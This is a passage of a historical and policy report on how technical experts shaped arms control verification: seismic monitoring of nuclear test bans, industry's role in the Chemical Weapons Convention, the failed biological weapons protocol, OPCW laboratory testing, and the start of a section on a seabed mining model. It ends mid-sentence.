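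Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August for the Conference of Experts. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville described it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and sent scientists with three fairly junior diplomats as observers. The Soviet Union expected a treaty to follow as a matter of course, and included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, in its delegation.

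The experts accepted only one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. When the first P-wave arrives, an explosion should push the ground upwards at every station, while an earthquake should pull it downwards at some of them. The Western experts noted that anyone could make a pull look like a push by switching a few wires, so it mattered who ran the stations.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, which he expected to identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a network that followed Penney's proposal, a middle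 position between the two sides. Nobody could say how well this network would perform, because there was data from only one nuclear explosion.

The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The West wanted every unexplained signal to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The conference did not settle this dispute. The National Security Archive notes that the conference's report was also ambiguous about who would staff the posts.

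### How new data upset the agreement

On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the planned network would be much weaker than the experts had thought. The Hardtack II underground tests, held in Nevada the previous October, suggested that it would meet its 90 percent standard at about 20 kilotons instead of five. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But only two of the eight explosions had produced signals good enough for this purpose.

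Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, explained the implications to Congress. His estimates were far too pessimistic, as the later figures in Richards and Zavales show:

| Quantity | Romney's estimate in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide per year | 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
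| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kilotons | About 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that look like five-kiloton tests, per year | 100 to 500 | About zero |

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a large enough cavity could weaken a test's signal by a factor of up to 300. An official American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists in late 1959. Bethe recalled that they seemed stunned, since the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory in principle but said there was no proof it would work in practice.

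The Soviet scientists knew enough to challenge the Hardtack data as well. They pointed out that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions were adequately calibrated. They also wanted to leave out stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where P-waves arrive weakly because of how they bend inside the Earth. Including these stations made the explosions look smaller, so more earthquakes seemed to match them. But the Soviet scientists mixed these criticisms with a legalistic complaint that the Americans had used a different seismometer from the one specified in Geneva. The group could not agree on conclusions, and the American, British and Soviet experts each wrote their own annex to its report.

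Even with experts of their own, both governments nearly agreed to a limit they misunderstood. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold. At the main site the Soviet Union later developed, magnitude 4.75 would have corresponded to about 2.5 kilotons, compared with 10 in Nevada. The treaty would therefore have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union, which neither government intended.

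An early clue to this difference came from a Soviet report that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced signals as strong as a five-kiloton nuclear test would have produced under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept this because Moscow had supplied no details to confirm it. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, consider the report understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two regions. The American experts had therefore rejected a claim that was probably right.

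Better data came too late to help the negotiators agree on a full ban. By 1962 American researchers had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States, which had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, now asked for eight to ten, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three. President Kennedy also faced opposition in Congress, and probably could not have got a full ban through the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty contained no verification system, and states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

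The pessimistic findings helped delay a full ban, but it is hard to say by how much, because many of the people who cited them opposed a ban anyway. The dispute also led the US government to fund research that eventually resolved much of it. Before 1960 the government had spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. The programme included a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963.

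### How large were the Soviet tests?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect tests of any of these sizes, and the argument that followed was about how to measure their yield.

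Seismologists convert a magnitude m into a yield Y, in kilotons, with an equation of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y.

They work out a and b from explosions of known size. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For Nevada they give a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. A Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 could therefore have either of these yields:

- With the Semipalatinsk equation, log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, so Y is about 158 kilotons.
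- With the Nevada equation, log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons.

So the same signal could come from a test close to the legal limit or from one more than three times as large. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) uses slightly different coefficients, which give 139 and 392 kilotons. The test site matters more than the exact coefficients. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well.

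American seismologists had known since the 1960s that an equation based on Nevada tests could give the wrong yield for a test in different geology. A 1965 test in the Aleutians had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada equation gave 300. Yet when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology. They chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

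The equations above show how much a half-correction matters, although the government's own coefficients were secret. For a test of 158 kilotons, the two sites differ by about 0.4 in magnitude. Subtracting the full 0.4 from 6.1 and applying the Nevada equation gives the correct yield. Subtracting only 0.2 gives about 280 kilotons, which looks like a serious violation.

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also argued that the measurements were too uncertain to verify the treaty. They described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just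 as likely to be measured above 600. A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error, and each additional test would increase its risk of exposure.

Seismologists could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining independent measurements, such as those from P-waves and surface waves. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n).

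If two methods of estimating a test's yield are each uncertain by a factor of two, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and adding a third such method reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error, so analysts would still have needed Soviet tests of known yield to correct for the geology.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. Analysts who applied the same methods to American tests found roughly as many above the limit. Some overshoot is normal when a country tests close to a limit, and the Office concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. The most persuasive support came from the Lawrence Livermore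 National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons. It did its own statistical study and found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The method works only if the host country announces the test and admits foreign technicians, so it cannot detect a secret test. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments tried it in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. Taken at face value, the results from Washington's preferred method put its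 own test above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons, although all these figures were within the expected error.

Both governments measured the size of the Kazakh explosion on site, and the Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Washington refused to publish the data, but in 1989 a Soviet journal printed a list of other yields. Outsiders could compare four of them with signals recorded in Norway, and all four matched to within 30 percent, the accuracy Washington claimed for CORRTEX. In its 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely", and in September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

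Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to postpone a complete ban. Both had taken part in the dispute, van der Vink as director of the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine at an environmental group that campaigned on the issue. A former Pentagon official on the other side of the dispute supported their account in 1988, writing that some people in government valued CORRTEX because discussing it took time that might otherwise go into negotiating a complete ban. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a ban also wanted to continue testing. Congress could question their conclusions because it had its own technical staff.

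Outside scientists supplied some of the missing data. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), Paine's organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviet Union also set off chemical explosions of known size so the scientists could study how the local rock carried seismic waves. One station clearly recorded an explosion of about ten tons from 255 kilometres away.

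These explosions were too small to settle the dispute over 150-kiloton tests, but the project showed that Moscow would allow American instruments into an area it had long kept secret. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the country. In 1988, the Geological Survey and a group of American universities reached their own agreement with the Academy, and permanent stations followed.

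### How Sweden gained influence

States without nuclear weapons had little say in the early talks. In 1962 the eight neutral members of the disarmament committee in Geneva, including Sweden, proposed that an international scientific commission decide which suspicious events to inspect. The Western powers rejected the idea.

Sweden could already check some claims for itself. One of its stations recorded the first Soviet underground test in October 1961, and Sweden's defence research institute published an analysis the following year. American supporters of a ban celebrated the detection of a Soviet test in February 1962 as the first of its kind, apparently unaware that Sweden had recorded an earlier one. Sweden had also studied whether to build its own bomb. When it gave up the idea in the late 1960s, the institute still had physicists who understood nuclear weapons, and it built a seismic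 observatory at Hagfors.

In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament committee set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments sent their own specialists, mostly seismologists, and states outside the committee could take part. The group's mandate left governments to decide whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban, which kept the group out of the political argument that had damaged Bethe's panel. Swedes chaired the group throughout. One of them, Ola Dahlman, chaired it from 1983 to 1996 and also advised Sweden's foreign ministry, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ola Dahlman*.

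The group tested its designs in three worldwide trials. In the 1984 trial, 37 countries sent measurements such as arrival times and wave heights over the network that weather services used. In the 1991 trial, 34 countries exchanged complete recordings and sent them to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. In the third trial, which began in 1995, continuous data went to a single centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the treaty, and the trial became the prototype for its monitoring system.

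Sweden combined this work with ordinary diplomacy. According to United Nations records, its delegate Inga Thorsson told the committee in early 1977, while the experts were preparing for their second session, that Sweden would soon present a draft treaty. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) attributes Sweden's reputation in disarmament to committed politicians and skilled diplomats as well as technical competence. Sweden's scientists influenced how the monitoring system would work, but they could not make the nuclear powers negotiate. Talks on a comprehensive treaty began in 1994, when the group had existed for 18 years.

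### A network that every signatory can use

The treaty's International Monitoring System includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts of 1958 had proposed. Fifty send data continuously, and the other 120 send recordings on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* explains that only radioactive material proves that an explosion was nuclear. After that test, seismologists could tell that there had been an explosion, but the network detected no radioactive material from it.

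The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which publishes lists of events with their times, locations and magnitudes. The centre can mark an event as probably natural, but it does not accuse anyone of testing. Each government reaches its own conclusion, usually with the help of a national data centre, which may be a few people in a geological survey or a university, or a large military laboratory. The national centre typically runs the country's own stations and analyses the data it receives from Vienna.

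All 187 states that have signed the treaty may use the raw recordings and the processed results, and well over a hundred have arranged access. A country with one seismologist can start from the Vienna centre's lists of events, while a country with a larger team can recalculate an event and add data from other stations. The treaty organisation also trains analysts and supplies software. Small states still depend on the centre for much of the processing, but they receive the same recordings as the nuclear powers and can ask any competent seismologist to examine them.

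The system is far more sensitive than the one planned in Geneva. According to Hafemeister's *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (2007), a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that the complete network would reliably identify explosions of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that stations less than about 1,600 kilometres away can have a lower threshold, around 0.02 kilotons in some places of interest. These figures are for explosions that nobody has tried to muffle.

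More sensitive instruments also record more small earthquakes near test sites, which can cause false alarms. On 16 August 1997, stations picked up a small event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and American officials leaked suspicions of a secret test. The geologist Lynn Sykes reviewed the affair in the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of a False Alarm*. The treaty permits experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction, but if an earthquake coincides with activity for these experiments, that activity can look like preparation for a test.

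University seismologists could investigate the American suspicion because stations in Norway, Finland and Russia published their data. They found strong evidence of an earthquake of about magnitude 3.3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*. A later Air Force study placed the event well offshore, which also pointed to an earthquake. A government with a seismologist and an internet connection could have checked the suspicion without access to American intelligence.

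### Whose ideas, and whose timing?

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, offers an explanation of how such technical ideas enter diplomacy. It appeared in the same special issue as Haas's work on epistemic communities, and describes a group of American strategists and scientists at RAND, universities and government advisory bodies in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They believed that even bitter rivals shared an interest in avoiding accidental war and surprise attack, and that limited agreements could make both sides safer. Members gained influence under Kennedy, and their ideas then reached Soviet scientists and officials through negotiations and private meetings. Unlike Haas's ozone community, which crossed borders from the start, this group began in one country, and its government helped to export its ideas. Adler's main example of the group's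 success was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on nuclear dangers, suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations to check a test ban. The Soviet government adopted the idea within months. But it presented the stations as a replacement for inspections, which it had always disliked, so it may have adopted the idea because it suited an existing policy.

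Political interests explain the timing of the agreements better than expertise does. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had made the American and Soviet leaders more willing to compromise. By the late 1960s, seismologists had the monitoring ability that Washington wanted, yet negotiations on the final test ban treaty began only after the Cold War. By then, Russia and the United States had already paused their tests, and they wanted other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Experts had much more influence on the content of the final test ban treaty, since its monitoring system came largely from trials that the Group of Scientific Experts had run.

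In 1999 the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could monitor it, according to Scientific American. As of late 2026 the treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

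The United States has accused China of a secret test and released details to support the charge, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can use it to demand an inspection of the Chinese site. But any signatory can ask its own seismologists to compare the American account with the network's recordings.

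## Why did the chemical weapons treaty need the chemical industry?

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but nobody can tell from a distance whether a factory is making insecticide or nerve gas. Governments that wanted to ban chemical weapons therefore had to let inspectors into privately owned plants, and they needed the owners' help to work out how. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It now has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

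### Chemicals with two uses

Many of the chemicals used to make weapons also have civilian uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it is also a raw material for mustard gas. A German chemist discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides, according to *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, a report for the US arms control agency (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991). During the treaty talks, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a ban on producing any methylphosphorus compound, the family of chemicals on which nerve agents are based. Western governments refused because the ban would have crippled lawful production and stopped research.

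The negotiators decided to ban purposes instead of substances. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or any precursor from which one could be made, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A plastics factory may use phosgene, for example, but nobody may load it into an artillery shell. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of in 1993. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any of the treaty's lists at the time, but the treaty already prohibited it as a weapon.

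Inspectors cannot see what an owner intends, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

| Group | Example | Yearly production that a company must declare | Yearly production that makes a site liable to routine inspection |
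|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest precursors, with few peaceful uses | Sarin | Over 100 grams, for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: precursors with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

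A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits, and unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration limit. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and contains no Schedule 1 chemical, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry*, a Swiss course for companies. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse.

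Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than chemical inspectors. Greco (1991) pointed out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that nuclear inspectors keep track of three elements (uranium, plutonium and thorium), whose radioactivity helps to reveal them. Chemical inspectors have to deal with a very large number of substances and need a wide range of equipment to detect them.

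### Learning to inspect a factory

Scientists began practising factory inspections long before most governments did. In the early 1970s the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together experts from East and West to study whether a company's phosphorus records could reveal secret nerve agent production, according to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012). The Pugwash movement, whose scientists had earlier proposed sealed seismic stations for the test ban, set up a study group on chemical weapons in 1974. Over 18 years the group held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries.

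The group's members visited chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Shell, Bayer and other companies cooperated, so some of their senior staff knew what a treaty would require before diplomats approached them. This account comes from Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). He took part in most of the work and calls his conclusions tentative. Pugwash forbids participants to disclose who said what, so it is hard to trace an idea from a meeting into the treaty.

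SIPRI also wrote for governments that lacked experts. It assumed that rich countries could do their own research, so it asked its writers to imagine their reader as a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation in Geneva. Its six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare appeared between 1971 and 1975, but Perry Robinson thinks any practical influence it had came from the draft chapters that delegations received beforehand.

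Finland's contribution grew out of its national Pugwash group, led by the radiochemist Jorma Miettinen. With money from the foreign ministry, Finnish chemists worked out how a laboratory could identify traces of a warfare agent in a dirty, diluted sample. With a Dutch defence laboratory, they organised tests in which several laboratories analysed samples and compared their methods. They published the results in 22 Blue Books between 1977 and 1994, according to the *Blue Book* page of VERIFIN, the institute that the project became.

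Finland did not become a full member of the disarmament conference in Geneva until 1996, but its chemists could speak there because they brought results. One of them presented the thirteenth volume in 1988 (Conference on Disarmament, 1988). A volume Finland submitted in 1992 described how laboratories in several countries had tested the procedures on imitation samples from a military site. Like Sweden with its seismologists, Finland gained a role by doing work that larger powers also needed.

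Governments then began to hold national trial inspections, in which officials acted as inspectors at a site in their own country. Australia reported one in the chemical industry in June 1986. By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had also conducted mock inspections, according to *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989). Ross and colleagues analysed more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites.

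The trials had their clearest effect on the rules for challenge inspections. Britain ran four at its own military sites using random selective access, in which inspectors enter only a random selection of the buildings or rooms. It concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. By 1991 the draft treaty included managed access, which allows the host to cover equipment or close off rooms if it finds another way to show that it is complying. The United States used two trials to test an East German idea for inspections that become more intrusive only if the earlier stages leave doubts. Several trial reports also found that inspectors and plant staff settled disputes over secrets faster when they cooperated. Greco took this as a reason to choose plants at random, since a company is less likely to feel accused if it is chosen that way.

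The negotiators still knew little about what inspections would cost. Ross and colleagues found that estimates for inspecting the same Schedule 2 plant ranged from three inspectors for three days (9 working days) to ten inspectors for five days (50 working days). Estimates of the number of such plants worldwide ran from 70 to 200. With one visit to each plant a year, inspections would take between 630 and 10,000 working days annually. Most of the uncertainty came from the lack of inspection procedures, so a delegation could not judge a proposed budget without asking what the inspectors would do at each plant.

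The weakness of all these trials was that the inspectors were citizens of the country they inspected. They had no reason to steal secrets, and the hosts had no weapons programme to hide from them. A better test came in 1990 and 1991, when Soviet delegations toured two commercial plants in the United States under a bilateral agreement. One plant belonged to DuPont, the company at the centre of the ozone talks.

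### What companies gained and gave up

In the late 1980s the talks were stuck on technical problems, including how to separate chemicals that mattered for weapons from those in legitimate use, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. Australia invited governments and companies to a conference in Canberra in September 1989, and 65 governments came. Representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The big producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and an Australian industry delegate said the world's chemical industry had never made a joint statement before. Industry associations kept meeting negotiators in Geneva and in June 1991 submitted joint proposals for verifying that factories were not making weapons.

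Companies had selfish reasons to help. Private sales had contributed to the spread of chemical weapons, and the press had linked European firms to Libya's programme. The treaty offered companies a way to show they were not involved. It also restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states that have not joined, so a company could lose customers if its government stayed out once enough other countries were in.

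In return for supporting the treaty, the companies got strong protection for their secrets. The treaty has an annex on confidentiality, which France first proposed in 1989. The OPCW's staff must sign secrecy agreements, and some information is not allowed to leave the plant. But a company cannot classify information itself. It has to persuade its government to do so, which means it depends on officials who understand the business.

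Companies also accepted yearly declarations and inspections with no end date. The European industry federation, CEFIC, wanted the additional inspections then under discussion to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, while most Western governments wanted them to cover Schedules 2 and 3 too. The final treaty comprom  ises. At Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted chemicals, inspectors check activities against the company's declaration, but they aim particularly to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Companies also liked facility agreements, which settle in advance what inspectors may do at a given plant. Sweden wanted to drop these agreements because of their cost. The treaty generally requires them for Schedule 2 plants, but not for Schedule 3 plants or those that make unlisted chemicals, which are far more numerous.

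Governments could check some of industry's claims but not all. Only a company really knows which details of its process a competitor would pay for. But a trial inspection could turn a general warning about trade secrets into a list of specific rooms, documents and samples. Officials could then ask whether covering a gauge or leaving a document in the plant would be enough to protect the secrets. The major powers also had military laboratories whose staff knew how to make chemical warfare agents, and many industrialised countries already inspected chemical plants to protect health and the environment. The basic chemistry was decades old and widely published, so chemical companies had less knowledge to withhold than AI companies do now.

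Military secrets became a bigger obstacle than commercial ones. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association was willing to accept all the verification measures if they protected confidential business information. But in 1991 the US government began to back away from challenge inspections that states could not refuse. With Australia, Britain and Japan, it proposed requiring inspectors to get the host's approval for the boundary of the site. The final treaty still barred refusals and allowed managed access, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

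Industry support helped again when parliaments had to approve the treaty, and Trapp considers it critical to ratification in many countries. In the United States, supporters included the manufacturers' association, which represented more than 90 percent of the capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The associations of the drug companies (PhRMA) and the biotechnology companies also backed the treaty.

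The scientists clearly influenced how inspections would work, since their plant visits came years before the government trials. They had less control over when governments would agree on the treaty. Serious negotiations began only in 1984, and they sped up because Iraq had used gas against Iran and American relations with the Soviet Union were improving.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. PhRMA, which had supported the chemical treaty, objected. In July 1998 it argued that inspections could expose proprietary information, damage companies' reputations and raise the price of medicines, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

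The companies had a better technical argument than chemical producers did. An inspector who takes a few drops of a chemical still has to learn how the company makes it in bulk, but living cells multiply, so someone who takes a sample of a valuable microbe may also have the means to produce it. A US law of 1999 recognised that one bacterial strain could represent a large part of a company's investment, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article co-written by a PhRMA executive. Thresholds in tonnes also make little sense for organisms that can grow from a single vial into a weapon within days or weeks. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the US State Department had arranged, added to the companies' opposition.

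Even so, the decision to reject the protocol was the government's. In May 2001 Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biological Weapons* reported that the Pentagon opposed the draft alongside the drug and biotechnology companies. The Arms Control Association, which supported the protocol, argued that the text already gave Washington what it wanted on every point Washington considered critical. The United States still rejected it on 25 July, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

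The comparison suggests that companies affect the terms of a treaty more than whether it is adopted, as long as the strongest government wants one. President George H. W. Bush wanted a chemical treaty and had offered large cuts in American stocks in September 1989. His son's administration doubted that inspections could ever verify a ban on biological weapons. But the science also differs between the two cases, so they cannot show what would have happened if PhRMA had supported the protocol. After the administration rejected the protocol, CSIS, an American research institute, invited drug industry scientists to plan the kind of trial inspections that had helped the chemical talks. Their plans came too late to influence the protocol.

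### How the OPCW tests laboratories now

The OPCW has a small laboratory of its own and sends samples from inspections and investigations to designated laboratories in member states. These laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which one laboratory adds chemicals to samples, the participants try to identify them, and another laboratory evaluates their reports. Participants have 15 days, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), an article by the British defence laboratory Dstl. To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation and either three A grades or two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It normally has to take a test every year.

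The latest results (OPCW, 2026) are from the fifty-eighth test for environmental samples, which involved 32 laboratories from 25 states and ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The samples contained seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol and a substance that forms when the nerve agent soman breaks down. Fourteen laboratories received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, while five trial participants received no grade. Five of the eight laboratories with a B missed an A because their data on the same obscure chemical were too weak.

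Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but still received a D, because it did not supply enough data for any of them. A trial participant from Tanzania named six and would have scored nothing for the same reason. The grading is strict because a finding may be used to accuse a government of using chemical weapons, and chemists in the accused country must be able to examine the evidence.

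OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories, four of them temporarily suspended, in 24 states as of March 2026. About one member state in eight has one. Most are military or defence laboratories. Brazil has the only one in Latin America, and Africa has none. The laboratories with recent grades of C or D are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so even a laboratory in a rich country with a large chemical industry can get a poor grade.

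States without a designated laboratory have to accept other countries' analyses, but they have reasons to trust the results. Laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran all take the same tests. After an inspection, at least two designated laboratories analyse any samples that leave the site, and the OPCW does not disclose which ones. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 scientists, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, advises the OPCW on matters such as how long samples stay usable.

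Every member must also have a national authority, an office that collects companies' declarations and deals with the OPCW. In the United States, the Commerce Department helps companies prepare for inspections and escorts inspectors through commercial plants, according to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. Many countries need outside training for this work. The OPCW and Malaysia held a practical course on inspections for Asian countries in 2026. VERIFIN has long trained chemists from developing countries, and a 2019 *Evaluation of the Training of Chemical Weapons Verification Project* for Finland's foreign ministry judged its teaching to be of the highest standard.

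A course can prepare an official to complete a declaration or receive inspectors, but a designated laboratory needs expensive instruments and years of practice. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the OPCW offers inexperienced laboratories an easier competency test and pairs them with experienced ones to exchange staff. Some African laboratories are close to designation. Nigeria and South Africa each received a B in the latest test, and a Moroccan police laboratory identified all seven chemicals as a trial participant. But a laboratory that only scores Bs will not qualify, and keeping the status is hard too. In 2024, Algeria's police laboratory became the first in Africa to win designation, but it was missing from the March 2026 list.

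## How have states with few experts fared in technical negotiations?

States with few experts have usually done badly in technical negotiations, but some have gained a good deal from outside knowledge that they could question. The networks and laboratories behind the arms control treaties took decades to build. In the late 1970s, delegations negotiating over deep-seabed minerals got help much faster from a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

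### A model of seabed mining

Manganese nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, lie on the Pacific floor about 18,000 feet down. In 1970 the United Nations declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973, had to decide what miners would pay to use it. The payments would go to a new International Seabed Authority, which represented mankind in the deal, as Pal explains in *Financial Arrangements*. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, chaired the group that negotiated the payments.

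At the Law of the Sea Conference, India, speaking for developing countries, wanted companies to pay $60 million for each deep-seabed mining site before mining began, while the United States wanted no initial fee. Nobody had ever run such a mine. Early enthusiasts had promised hundreds of billions of dollars, and the companies had an obvious reason to understate what they could pay. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference* summarises this account from *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook.

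The MIT team, led by J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, published its model in March 1978. It simulated the costs and income of an imaginary American consortium. A later version, described by Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1982), in *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties*, covers exploration, ships, pipelines, a processing plant on the American west coast and 25 years of production at three million dry tons a year. Models of this kind calculate a project's yearly rate of return, r, from

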